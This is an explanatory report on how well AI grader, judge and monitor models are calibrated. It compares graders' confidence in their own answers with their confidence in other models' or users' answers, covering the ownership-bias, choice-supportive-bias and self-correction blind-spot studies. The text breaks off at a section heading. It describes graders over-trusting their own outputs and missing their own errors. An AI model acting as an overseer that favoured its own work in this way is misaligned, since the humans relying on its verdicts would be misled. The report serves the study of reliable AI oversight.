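# Calibration of AI graders on their own answers and on other models' answers

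## Calibration, model graders and how to compare them fairly

A model grader is an AI model, usually a large language model, that judges whether an answer or action is correct, good or safe. Researchers also call it a judge, a verifier, a monitor or an overseer. Developers use graders to score benchmark answers, filter training data and pick out cases that need human review, because people cannot read everything that models produce. The grader is sometimes the same model that wrote the answer, or a close relative of it. Its verdict often comes with a degree of confidence. Anyone relying on the grader needs to know whether that confidence matches how often its verdicts are correct, and whether the match is better when it judges another model's answers than when it judges its own.

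Suppose a model is asked "Who was the third president of the United States?", answers "James Monroe", and gives that answer an 85% chance of being right. A second model, shown the same question and answer, gives it a 40% chance. The right answer is Thomas Jefferson, so the second model's estimate was closer. But one answer is weak evidence of which model's confidence to trust, since even an excellent forecaster will give 85% to some claims that turn out false. Comparing the models requires many graded answers and a rule for scoring their confidence against the outcomes.

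### Calibration and discrimination

A grader is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often the answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is the separate ability to give correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones, whatever the absolute level of the scores. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

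Ten answers, six of them correct, are enough to pull the two qualities apart. The graders in this table are invented.

| Grader's habit | Confidence in the six correct answers | Confidence in the four incorrect answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same score for everything | 0.6 for all | 0.6 for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| High scores for everything, a little higher for correct answers | 0.95 for all | 0.85 for all | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |
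| Moderate scores with some mistakes | 0.8 for four, 0.4 for two | 0.8 for one, 0.4 for three | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The grader that scores every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Although the grader with the high scores separates the two perfectly, anyone who takes its 0.85 at face value will accept four wrong answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps:

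ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

The sum runs over the groups, n is the number of answers in a group and N the number overall. For the grader with the high scores this comes to 0.6 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.37. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence p in each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

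Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both. The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination, so the moderate grader scores better on it than the constant one, even though their ECEs are equal. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its real belief. ECE lacks that property, and its value depends on how the researcher chooses the groups. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of confidence methods for scientific questions, warns against relying on ECE alone.

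A grader can have good discrimination and still be poorly calibrated. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) points out that any strictly increasing rescaling of a grader's scores leaves its AUROC unchanged. Halving every score, for example, preserves the ranking but makes the scores useless as probabilities. Choosing the best of several answers to one question requires only a good ranking, but a rule such as "accept anything above 0.8 and send the rest to a person" also requires calibration. Papers do not always distinguish the two terms. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for instance, uses "calibration" for what this report calls discrimination.

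### Three ways to obtain a confidence

A researcher can measure a model's confidence by reading its internal probabilities, asking it for a number, or running it repeatedly and counting how often its answers agree.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) named the probability method P(True). The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, followed by two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The researcher records the probability the model assigns to "True", rather than which option it would pick. This requires access to the model's token probabilities (the probability it gives to each possible next piece of text), which many commercial models do not expose.

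A stated percentage needs no such access. Evaluators ask the model for a number, typically from 0 to 100, which works with any model that can follow instructions. But the number may partly reflect how the model follows the prompt's wording rather than any underlying uncertainty.

In the agreement method, often called self-consistency, a researcher asks a model the same question several times with some randomness in the sampling. If eight of ten runs give the same answer, that answer's confidence is 0.8. For a grader, the researcher usually has the model judge the same answer several times instead, and counts how often it judges the answer correct. The difference matters when comparing confidence on a model's own answers with confidence on others' answers. Agreement among answers reflects how consistently the model answers the question, while agreement among verdicts reflects how consistently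 it judges one particular answer, which may come from any source.

The methods can give very different results for the same grader. In a test on 490 pairs of answers, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared a judge's probability that answer A beats answer B with how often A won. When the token probabilities averaged 0.98, A won 61% of the time, and when they averaged 0.03, A won 31% of the time. Stated probabilities were more accurate overall, but not at every level. A won 76% of the time when they averaged 0.88, but only 46% when they averaged 0.69. The mean error over the groups was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. A likely reason for the difference is that token probabilities reflect the model's certainty after it has already chosen an answer.

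*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that when a judge writes its verdict in a structured data format, the probability of the verdict token tends to be above 0.999 and carries almost no information. For three judges from the Qwen3.5 family, token probabilities were generally higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones (AUROC between 0.32 and 0.49). A claim that a model is overconfident in its own work therefore needs to include how the researchers measured its confidence.

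### The 2022 experiments on self-evaluation

Much of this vocabulary comes from a study by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They tested four language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which had been trained only to predict text, with no further training as assistants. Each model answered trivia questions, filled in missing words, did arithmetic and school mathematics, and wrote short programs. The researchers then gave each model its own answers under the heading "Proposed Answer", and it produced a P(True) for each one.

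The largest model could distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones to a useful degree. Answers it rated as more than 50% likely to be correct were right far more often than its answers overall. Without worked examples in the prompt, its probabilities were poorly calibrated and were close to 50% for typical answers. Adding worked examples fixed much of this, mainly by improving calibration, with less effect on AUROC. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them also helped.

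Kadavath and colleagues suspected that a model's own answers are harder for it to judge than answers from other sources. A model produces answers that it finds plausible, so they probably lie near the boundary between what it accepts and what it rejects. To check, they had models of each size grade answers from models of the other sizes. Larger models were better graders, and smaller models' answers were easier for graders of every size to sort into correct and incorrect.

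This result was driven by the size of the model that wrote the answers, presumably because small models make cruder mistakes. Whether a model was grading its own answers need not have mattered. Every other model's answers were easier for the 52-billion-parameter model to grade than its own, but for the smallest model, its own answers were the easiest in the pool. The result therefore doesn't show that models in general judge others better than themselves, as is sometimes claimed.

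A separate experiment came closer to testing one model's self-knowledge against another's. The team trained models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, which had the same design but different training texts, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the 650 questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, B averaged 0.477 and A 0.408. In both cases, the model that answered correctly had the higher average, by around six percentage points.

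The team then trained each model to predict its own successes and the other model's. For B's successes, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. For A's successes, both gave 0.863. Such a predictor therefore seems to learn mostly how hard a question is for models in general, plus a small and unreliable amount about the model itself.

Unlike these models, the assistants that now serve as graders have been further trained on human preferences. In a brief test, the same team found such an assistant badly miscalibrated before any adjustment, because that training pushes probabilities towards the extremes. Flattening the probabilities by one fixed factor largely corrected the miscalibration on three different tests.

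### What "own" and "others'" can mean

The phrase "judging its own answer" covers three facts about an answer, and an experiment can change one without changing the other two.

The actual author is the model that wrote the text. A model that holds a false belief will tend to write the false answer and later, as a grader, approve it. This effect would persist even if the researcher completely hid the answer's origin.

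The apparent author is the model or person that the prompt makes the text seem to come from. The same words can appear as the grader's own earlier reply, as a message from the user, or as an unattributed "proposed answer". Kadavath and colleagues note that a language model typically has no explicit way of knowing whether it wrote a text or received it from a third party, so any effect of apparent authorship has to come from how the prompt presents the text or from a recognisable style.

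Relatedness is the degree to which the grader and the author share a design and training data. Two models from the same family may have learned the same misconceptions, in which case replacing one with the other as the author changes little about an answer except who wrote it. In the 2022 comparison across sizes, all the models belonged to one series, the actual author varied, and the prompt did not say which model had written each answer.

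An experiment that compares how a model grades its own replies with how it grades a rival company's replies changes all of these at once, and usually answer quality too. If the grader is more lenient with its own text, the cause might be a shared false belief, the label, a familiar style, or better answers. Self-preference in the strict sense is a tendency to favour one's own output beyond what its quality warrants, so only the leniency that remains after controlling for answer quality counts.

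### Why raw comparisons mislead

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that ECE and the Brier score depend heavily on how many answers are correct, so these scores cannot be compared directly between sets of answers with different accuracy.

Suppose a model gives the same confidence q to every answer, and a share a of the answers is correct. All the answers fall into one group, and the formulas collapse to:

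ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

When q is 0.9, a model with accuracy 0.8 has an ECE of 0.1 and a Brier score of 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17. A model with accuracy 0.6 has an ECE of 0.3 and a Brier score of 0.81 − 0.48 = 0.33. The more accurate model has one third of the other's ECE, although both reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer.

The effect also occurs when confidence varies. Suppose two models have the same distribution of confidence on their correct answers, with mean m₁, and the same distribution on their incorrect answers, with mean m₀. If both are overconfident at every confidence level, their ECEs differ by the accuracy gap multiplied by (1 − m₁ + m₀). With means of 0.9 and 0.7, a 20-percentage-point accuracy gap produces an ECE gap of 0.16, solely because the models have different proportions of correct answers.

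The gap matters to users. Someone who trusts predictions to which a model assigns 0.9 will be misled more often if 60% of them come true than if 80% do. But it is a mistake for a researcher to treat the gap as evidence that one model is better at recognizing when it is likely to be wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between a grader's own answers and another model's. Suppose a grader gives every answer a score of 0.9, and that 60% of its own answers and 80% of a stronger model's answers are right. Its ECE is 0.3 on its own answers and 0.1 on the other model's. This gap comes entirely from the difference in accuracy, since the grader scores every answer the same, but it could be mistaken for a specific blindness to its own errors.

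#### Three controlled comparisons

Yang and colleagues propose a framework called ACE, for accuracy-controlled evaluation, with three ways of making the comparison fairer.

*Instance alignment* keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which makes their accuracy identical. In the experiments, this retained a median of 78% of the questions and never less than 55%.

*Distribution alignment* keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers so that its accuracy matches the other model's. For example, lowering a model's accuracy from 80% to 60% requires giving each correct answer a weight of 0.75 and each incorrect answer a weight of 2.

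*Candidate alignment* pools both models' answers and has each model rate all of them. Both therefore grade the same answers to the same questions, with the same proportion of errors. This comparison matters most for model graders because it tests them at grading, while the other two concern each model's confidence in its own answers. It can also show whether a model rates its own answers above better-supported ones from the other model.

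The team applied this to pairs of openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families. Some pairs compared a small model with a large one, and others compared a model using extended reasoning with the same model using little or none. The questions came from five test sets, two of factual knowledge and three of reasoning. Across 40 combinations of model pair and test set, the gap in accuracy correlated with the gap in raw ECE at −0.67 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45), so models with a larger lead in accuracy tended to appear better calibrated.

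Controlling for accuracy often changed which model looked better calibrated. In comparisons of small and large models, the model that looked better on raw scores lost its lead in up to 53% of cases, depending on the confidence method and the type of control. For extended reasoning, the rate reached 65% when confidence came from agreement among samples and the control was a shared pool of answers. Of 720 comparisons, 265 reversed, but many of these reversals were narrow, and only 122 held in at least 95% of random resamplings of the questions. Reversals were noticeably more common when the two models' accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points.

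Two pairs on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers, show how differently the controls can behave. The figures are expected calibration error (ECE), calculated from stated percentages for the Qwen models and from agreement among samples for the Llama models.

| Comparison | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.328 | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.170 |
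| Instance alignment | 0.270 | 0.276 | 0.280 | 0.139 |
| Distribution alignment | 0.328 | 0.400 | 0.194 | 0.118 |
| Candidate alignment | 0.284 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.300 |

The large Qwen model answered 72% of the questions correctly and the small one 41%. The large model's apparent advantage in calibration disappears when each model rates its own answers and the two sets are matched for accuracy, but it returns when both models rate the same pool of answers. The large Llama model stays ahead of the small one when each rates its own answers, but falls behind on the shared pool. Calibration on one's own answers and calibration as a grader seem to be different skills, or at least a score for one can't substitute for a score for the other.

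Distribution alignment can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated, which makes some of the reversal rates hard to interpret. For example, a model that always reports 0.8 confidence and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, as does one that always reports 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Reweighting the stronger model's results to 60% accuracy raises its ECE to 0.2, so it seems worse calibrated than the other model. Selecting questions by their outcome, as instance alignment does, can have a similar effect. The shared pool avoids this problem because it needs no reweighting or selection by outcome. Yang and colleagues recommend distribution alignment as the default and treat the shared pool as a diagnostic, which makes sense for ranking models as answerers but less so for ranking them as graders.

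Even in a shared pool, comparing a grader's ECE on its own answers with its ECE on other models' answers doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, because the two sets usually differ in accuracy, which can also affect ECE. A sound design either has two graders rate the same answers or matches a grader's own answers with other models' answers that are correct equally often.

### How well calibrated graders are

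Most current models claim more confidence than their accuracy supports, in their own answers as well as in their verdicts on other people's.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, reports that models' confidence in their own answers exceeds their accuracy on average. The excess is largest on hard tasks, and on the easiest tasks the models are underconfident. One would expect this pattern if confidence changes with difficulty, but by too little.

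Brier scores vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage confidence in each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of single words from known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Scores ranged from a best of 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to a worst of 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

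Accuracy explains only part of this spread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered about 69% of the questions correctly, but their ECEs were 0.096 and 0.198, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, at 82.7%, but a higher ECE than Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 76.0% correctly.

The main evidence on overconfidence in model judges comes from *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026). It tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error. Each judge picked a response and stated its confidence. The last column of the selected results below is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum equals a judge's average confidence if the judge is overconfident at every level of confidence. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on that average.

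| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.774 | 0.118 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.643 | 0.180 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.631 | 0.264 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.497 | 0.393 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.203 | 0.742 | 0.95 |

Accuracy varies widely among the 14 judges, but the sum of accuracy and ECE varies little, and for ten of them it lies between 0.88 and 0.95. A model that gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer would produce a similar pattern, so most of the differences in ECE between these judges reflect differences in accuracy. Accuracy alone does not explain a few of the differences. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate, but Claude Sonnet 4 was less overconfident. Changing the confidence method did not make the weaker judges well calibrated. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.39 with stated confidence, 0.47 with ten repeated verdicts and 0.45 with token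 probabilities.

JudgeBench is deliberately difficult, so these figures probably overstate the problem in routine use. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) covers a milder setting, in which seven models of 4 to 120 billion parameters graded human students' answers in chemistry, general science and electronics. No model had written any of the answers, so ownership could not affect the grading. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 78%. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement among five verdicts and 0.235 for token probability.

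Larger models in this study were two to four percentage points more accurate on all three sets of answers, but the effect of size on calibration depended on how confidence was measured. With stated confidence, average ECE fell from 0.197 in the small models to 0.142 in the large ones. With token probability, ECE rose on two of the three sets. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues say that size helps accuracy more than calibration, but it would fit their numbers better to say that size helps accuracy more reliably.

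Discrimination was weak throughout, with average AUROC between 0.54 and 0.66 over all combinations of method, model size and subject, partly because the graders used so little of the confidence scale. Of the stated and token-based confidences, 86% were above 0.8, and all five repeated verdicts agreed in 89.5% of cases. With an expected error rate of 5% on automated grades, a school could have automated at most a fifth of the grades, even with the best model on the easiest set.

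Müller and colleagues reach the opposite ranking of methods for scientific questions. They found that agreement among samples was the most reliable signal and that stated confidence was biased. The two results may be compatible, because their models were answering questions, and an uncertain model can give many different answers. A grader that can only say yes or no has two options, and five votes produce just three possible levels of agreement. If that is the explanation, agreement may work better for checking a model's own answers than for checking another model's, and a study that uses it for both will introduce a difference between them through the method itself.

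A grader's calibration holds for only one kind of task. Afrin and Shihab had 13 judges state the probability that answers from two small models were correct, in eight areas from mathematics to summarisation. In their main set of comparisons, the mean Brier score before any correction was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 that comes from saying 0.5 every time. They then fitted corrections on one area and applied them in another. The change in answer accuracy between the two areas was a poor guide to whether a correction would carry over. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when the answers came from the other small model. A simple rescaling fitted to sixteen labelled answers from the new area worked better, with a harm rate of 0.09, against 0.34 for a correction carried over from elsewhere.

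## Confidence in an answer shown as the model's own or as the user's

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Researchers can put any words in either kind of turn, so they can show a model the same answer once as its own earlier reply and once as part of the user's message, and see whether its confidence changes. Because both versions contain the same answers, differences in accuracy can't distort the comparison.

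In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran this test on six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

In one version of the prompt, the user asks the question, the assistant's turn gives one of the options, and the user then asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct. In the other, the user gives both the question and the answer in the same message and asks about "the answer". The team measured confidence with P(True), with a stated percentage, and with a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

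Every model was more confident, by every method, when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias".

| Method | Average rise in confidence | Average rise in ECE | Smallest rise in confidence | Largest rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 | 0.070 (Qwen3 30B) | 0.312 (Gemma 3 4B) |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.015 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 0.354 (Qwen3 30B) |
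| Choice of phrase | 0.268 | 0.261 | 0.025 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 0.461 (Qwen3 30B) |

The rise in confidence varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Qwen3 30B had the smallest rise by P(True) and the largest by the other two methods, so ranking models by ownership bias depends on how confidence is measured. Model size had no consistent effect. With stated percentages, the larger Llama model had a smaller rise than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen3 and Gemma models had bigger rises than their smaller versions.

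The two prompts differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer. One uses "your answer" and the other "the answer", and the second introduces the text as a multiple-choice question "(with answer)", without stating that the user believes the answer. The answer in the user's message is therefore close to unattributed, and the model has hardly any user opinion to agree with. This weakens the contrast that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues draw between their result and sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, which should make a model more confident in the user's answer.

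### The part played by instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests, damaged calibration even before answers were attributed to the model or the user. When the team read confidence directly from the probabilities of the four answer letters, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. Adding the turn markers raised ECE by another 0.027.

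The pattern was similar when they asked for confidence explicitly. These are average ECEs over the six models:

| Model and format | P(True) | Stated percentage | Choice of phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, without turn markers | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

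Putting the answer in the assistant's turn raises ECE by only 0.02 to 0.06 compared with using the tuned models without turn markers, while putting it in the user's turn lowers ECE by 0.08 to 0.21. On average, most of the gap between the two turns may therefore come from extra caution about an answer in the user's message, and less from extra trust in the model's own answer. This evidence is only suggestive because the formats differ in several ways. Llama 3.1 70B also shows the opposite pattern when confidence is stated as a percentage.

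### Why forced answers exaggerate the damage

For each question, the researchers inserted each of the four options into the prompt in turn as the model's "own" answer. Three quarters of these answers were therefore wrong, and most were answers that the model would not have given.

This makes the rise in ECE hard to interpret. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE on this set is simply:

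ECE = mean confidence − 0.25

When models are overconfident, any general rise in confidence raises ECE by the same amount, whatever its cause. The models were far too confident on the whole. A model's confidence in the four mutually exclusive options should total 100%, but the average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, with the answers in the user's turn, and between 198% and 315% with them in the assistant's turn. For the two methods that use stated confidence, the average rise in ECE (0.179 and 0.261) almost equals the average rise in confidence (0.181 and 0.268), as expected. The ECE figures for these methods therefore add little to the finding that confidence rose.

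The same rise could improve calibration on answers that a model chose itself. With the turn markers in place, the six models answered between 58% and 83% of the questions correctly. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the answers it chooses, and gives them an average confidence of 0.7 when they appear in the user's turn. A rise to 0.8 in the assistant's turn would make its confidence match its accuracy. If its confidence started at 0.9, the same rise would make its calibration worse. The published averages combine all four options, so they don't show which case is typical.

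Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation for the rise. They suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own process of generating answers, and so assumes it had a reason for any answer it gave. For a model that is usually right, "I chose B" is some evidence for B. In this experiment, that statement is false for most of the options, and the model has no memory with which to check it. A breakdown by correctness fits this explanation. Some wrong answers, probably ones the model would never have picked, received a confidence near zero in the user's turn but up to 60% in the assistant's turn.

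The proposed remedy copies a model's answer into a user's message before asking how confident the model is in it. This requires no retraining and works through any chat interface. In the MMLU test, it lowered average ECE for all three methods, although the ECE for stated percentages was still very poor, at 0.429. But on a set where 75% of the answers are wrong, almost anything that lowers confidence will look like an improvement. For example, a model that replied "25%" every time would have an ECE of zero. For Qwen3 4B, the remedy lowered average P(True) by 0.164 but left ECE almost unchanged (0.214 before and 0.212 after), which can happen when a method replaces overconfidence with underconfidence.

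Further tests used one proposed answer instead of a list of options. Average confidence was again higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's, by 0.10 to 0.20 on GSM8K (school mathematics), 0.08 to 0.11 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 0.08 to 0.20 on MMLU questions without their options. The effect nearly disappeared in some cases. For example, Qwen3 30B's stated percentages rose by only 0.007 on GSM8K. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the answers in these tests self-generated, but they also call the inserted MMLU options "assistant-generated", so the term doesn't establish that the models wrote the answers. GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model in the study, and its confidence on MMLU rose by 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222 for the three methods.

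### Showing or hiding an answer the model really chose

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied choices that models had actually made. In the main experiment, they asked Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was the latitude of a given city, and recorded its choice and its confidence. They then asked again in a new prompt, which either showed the first answer in the model's earlier turn or had "xx" in its place. The model could not remember the hidden answer, as a person would, because a language model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next unless the new prompt includes it.

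The second prompt also included advice attributed to another, fictitious language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or had its answer blanked out. The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as a figure between 50% (chance) and 100%. The model answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations of display, advice and stated accuracy. The team measured confidence from token probabilities, which they had first rescaled to match accuracy on 40,000 other questions (ECE 0.09 after rescaling). They tracked confidence in the option the model chose first, even when it later switched.

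Seeing its first answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With the answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer. The visible answer contains no new information about the city, so an ideal reasoner's confidence would not have changed. With the answer hidden and no advice, the model's confidence stayed almost exactly the same on average. This partly answers a question left open by the forced MMLU answers, because it shows that confidence also rises for answers a model really chose, and that the rise here is unwarranted.

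Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people, and they tested three simpler explanations:

- *Copying.* The model might repeat the visible answer without considering the question again. The team asked which of two numbers was even and showed a wrong answer as the model's own. It changed that answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real answer.
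- *Information in the prompt.* A visible answer might outweigh knowledge that the model has to recall. But the bias persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.
- *Any earlier answer.* The model might stick to whatever answer it sees first. When the prompt credited the visible answer to another model of similar size, the effect disappeared: the model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

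The last result is the best evidence that apparent authorship matters, because the visible answer still gave the model something to anchor on.

Other models behaved similarly. The visible answer raised confidence by about 0.2 in Gemma 3 27B and by 0.14 in GPT-4o. The researchers could not obtain token probabilities for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, but it changed its answer in 18.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 42.6% when it was hidden.

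These confidences all came from token probabilities. In the MMLU test, the rise was larger on average for stated confidence than for P(True). The later paper *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) may help to explain why. In that study, models answered a question, reported their confidence, and then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. If stated confidence mostly expresses readiness to stand by an answer, as the title suggests, then a prompt in which the model has already given that answer should raise its stated confidence.

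### Overconfidence and excessive doubt in the same model

The same models that clung to a visible answer gave far too much weight to contrary advice. Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in confidence with the one that Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, suppose a model has 80% confidence in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The new confidence should be:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

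The model should become less confident but keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence after contrary advice by 2.58 times as much as it should have, on average. In the example, a drop of that size would lower its confidence to 0.37, and it would switch answers. After supportive advice, its confidence changed by about the right amount, 1.1 times the ideal. The ratios for contrary advice were 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o.

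The effect was strong in Gemma 3 12B. With two options, a rational model should switch only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When its answer was hidden, Gemma switched more often than not whenever its confidence was below 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for one with 60%, and 0.96 for one with 70%. It therefore tended to abandon an answer it had given a 75% chance of being correct, even when the adviser was no better than a coin toss.

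The next table shows the average difference between each model's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence that Bayes' rule prescribes. Positive numbers mean overconfidence and negative numbers underconfidence.

| What the second prompt contained | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden, no advice | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Answer visible, no advice | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
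| Answer hidden, contrary advice | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Answer visible, contrary advice | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.25 |

A model can be overconfident in its own answer and still doubt it too much under criticism, and the balance depends on the model. In the two Gemma models, these errors roughly cancel when the prompt contains both the answer and the objection, which is why Gemma 3 27B looks almost perfectly calibrated in that condition. GPT-4o remains badly underconfident. When the adviser disagreed, it dropped its visible answer in 83.8% of cases, only slightly less often than when the answer was hidden (87.9%).

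Plain sycophancy doesn't seem to explain these results, because a model that simply deferred to others would also overreact to agreement, and these models didn't. The advice came from a named kind of source with a stated accuracy, so an ordinary user's "are you sure?" may affect models differently. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that in longer conversations, users' feedback can mislead models and worsen their calibration.

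Anyone who applies the remedy from the MMLU study should distinguish the effect of moving an answer into the user's turn from the effect of adding a sceptical remark to it. The move may remove an unwarranted boost in confidence, but the remark could push confidence too low, and the result would then reflect the remark more than the answer.

### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

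Higher confidence does harm mainly when it lets mistakes through. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured this more directly by testing whether models correct an error rather than how sure they are. It inserted the same error either into the user's message, which the model then answered, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In Tsui's illustration, the question is what 1 + 1 is, followed by "The answer is 3." The model corrected the error when it came from the user, but ended its reply without correcting it when the error was in its own turn.

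Tsui tested 14 open models without extended reasoning on three sets of problems: trivial questions, school mathematics with errors that GPT-4.1 had inserted, and harder mathematics with real errors from a language model's solutions. The table gives the average share of cases in which a model reached the correct final answer.

| Where the error was | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
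|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines the "blind spot" as the proportion of a model's success on the user's errors that it loses on its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

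The average blind spot was 64.5%. The models had the knowledge to correct many of these errors, since they corrected them in the user's text. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

Training data is a likely explanation for models' blind spot for their own errors. Ordinary instruction-tuning examples contain polished answers, typically without words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a correction. Examples produced by reasoning models often contain dozens of these words. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples from reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Reasoning models themselves showed little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better on errors in their own text than on errors in the user's.

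The design does not isolate authorship. When the answer is shown as the user's, the model replies to a finished message, but when it is shown as the model's own, the model continues an unfinished one, where it is natural to carry on. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate authorship from this difference, and limits the claim to "conversational role". The model is also not asked to check its work, whereas a grader is explicitly asked to judge.

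The inserted errors also make the problem look easier to fix than it is. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This share consists of errors that the models had the knowledge to fix but missed in their own text, so it is a lower bound on the effect of role. Moving the text to the user's turn did not help with the rest, many of which probably reflect false beliefs or missing skills that don't change when a model believes someone else wrote the answer.

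### Position in the conversation and authorship in words

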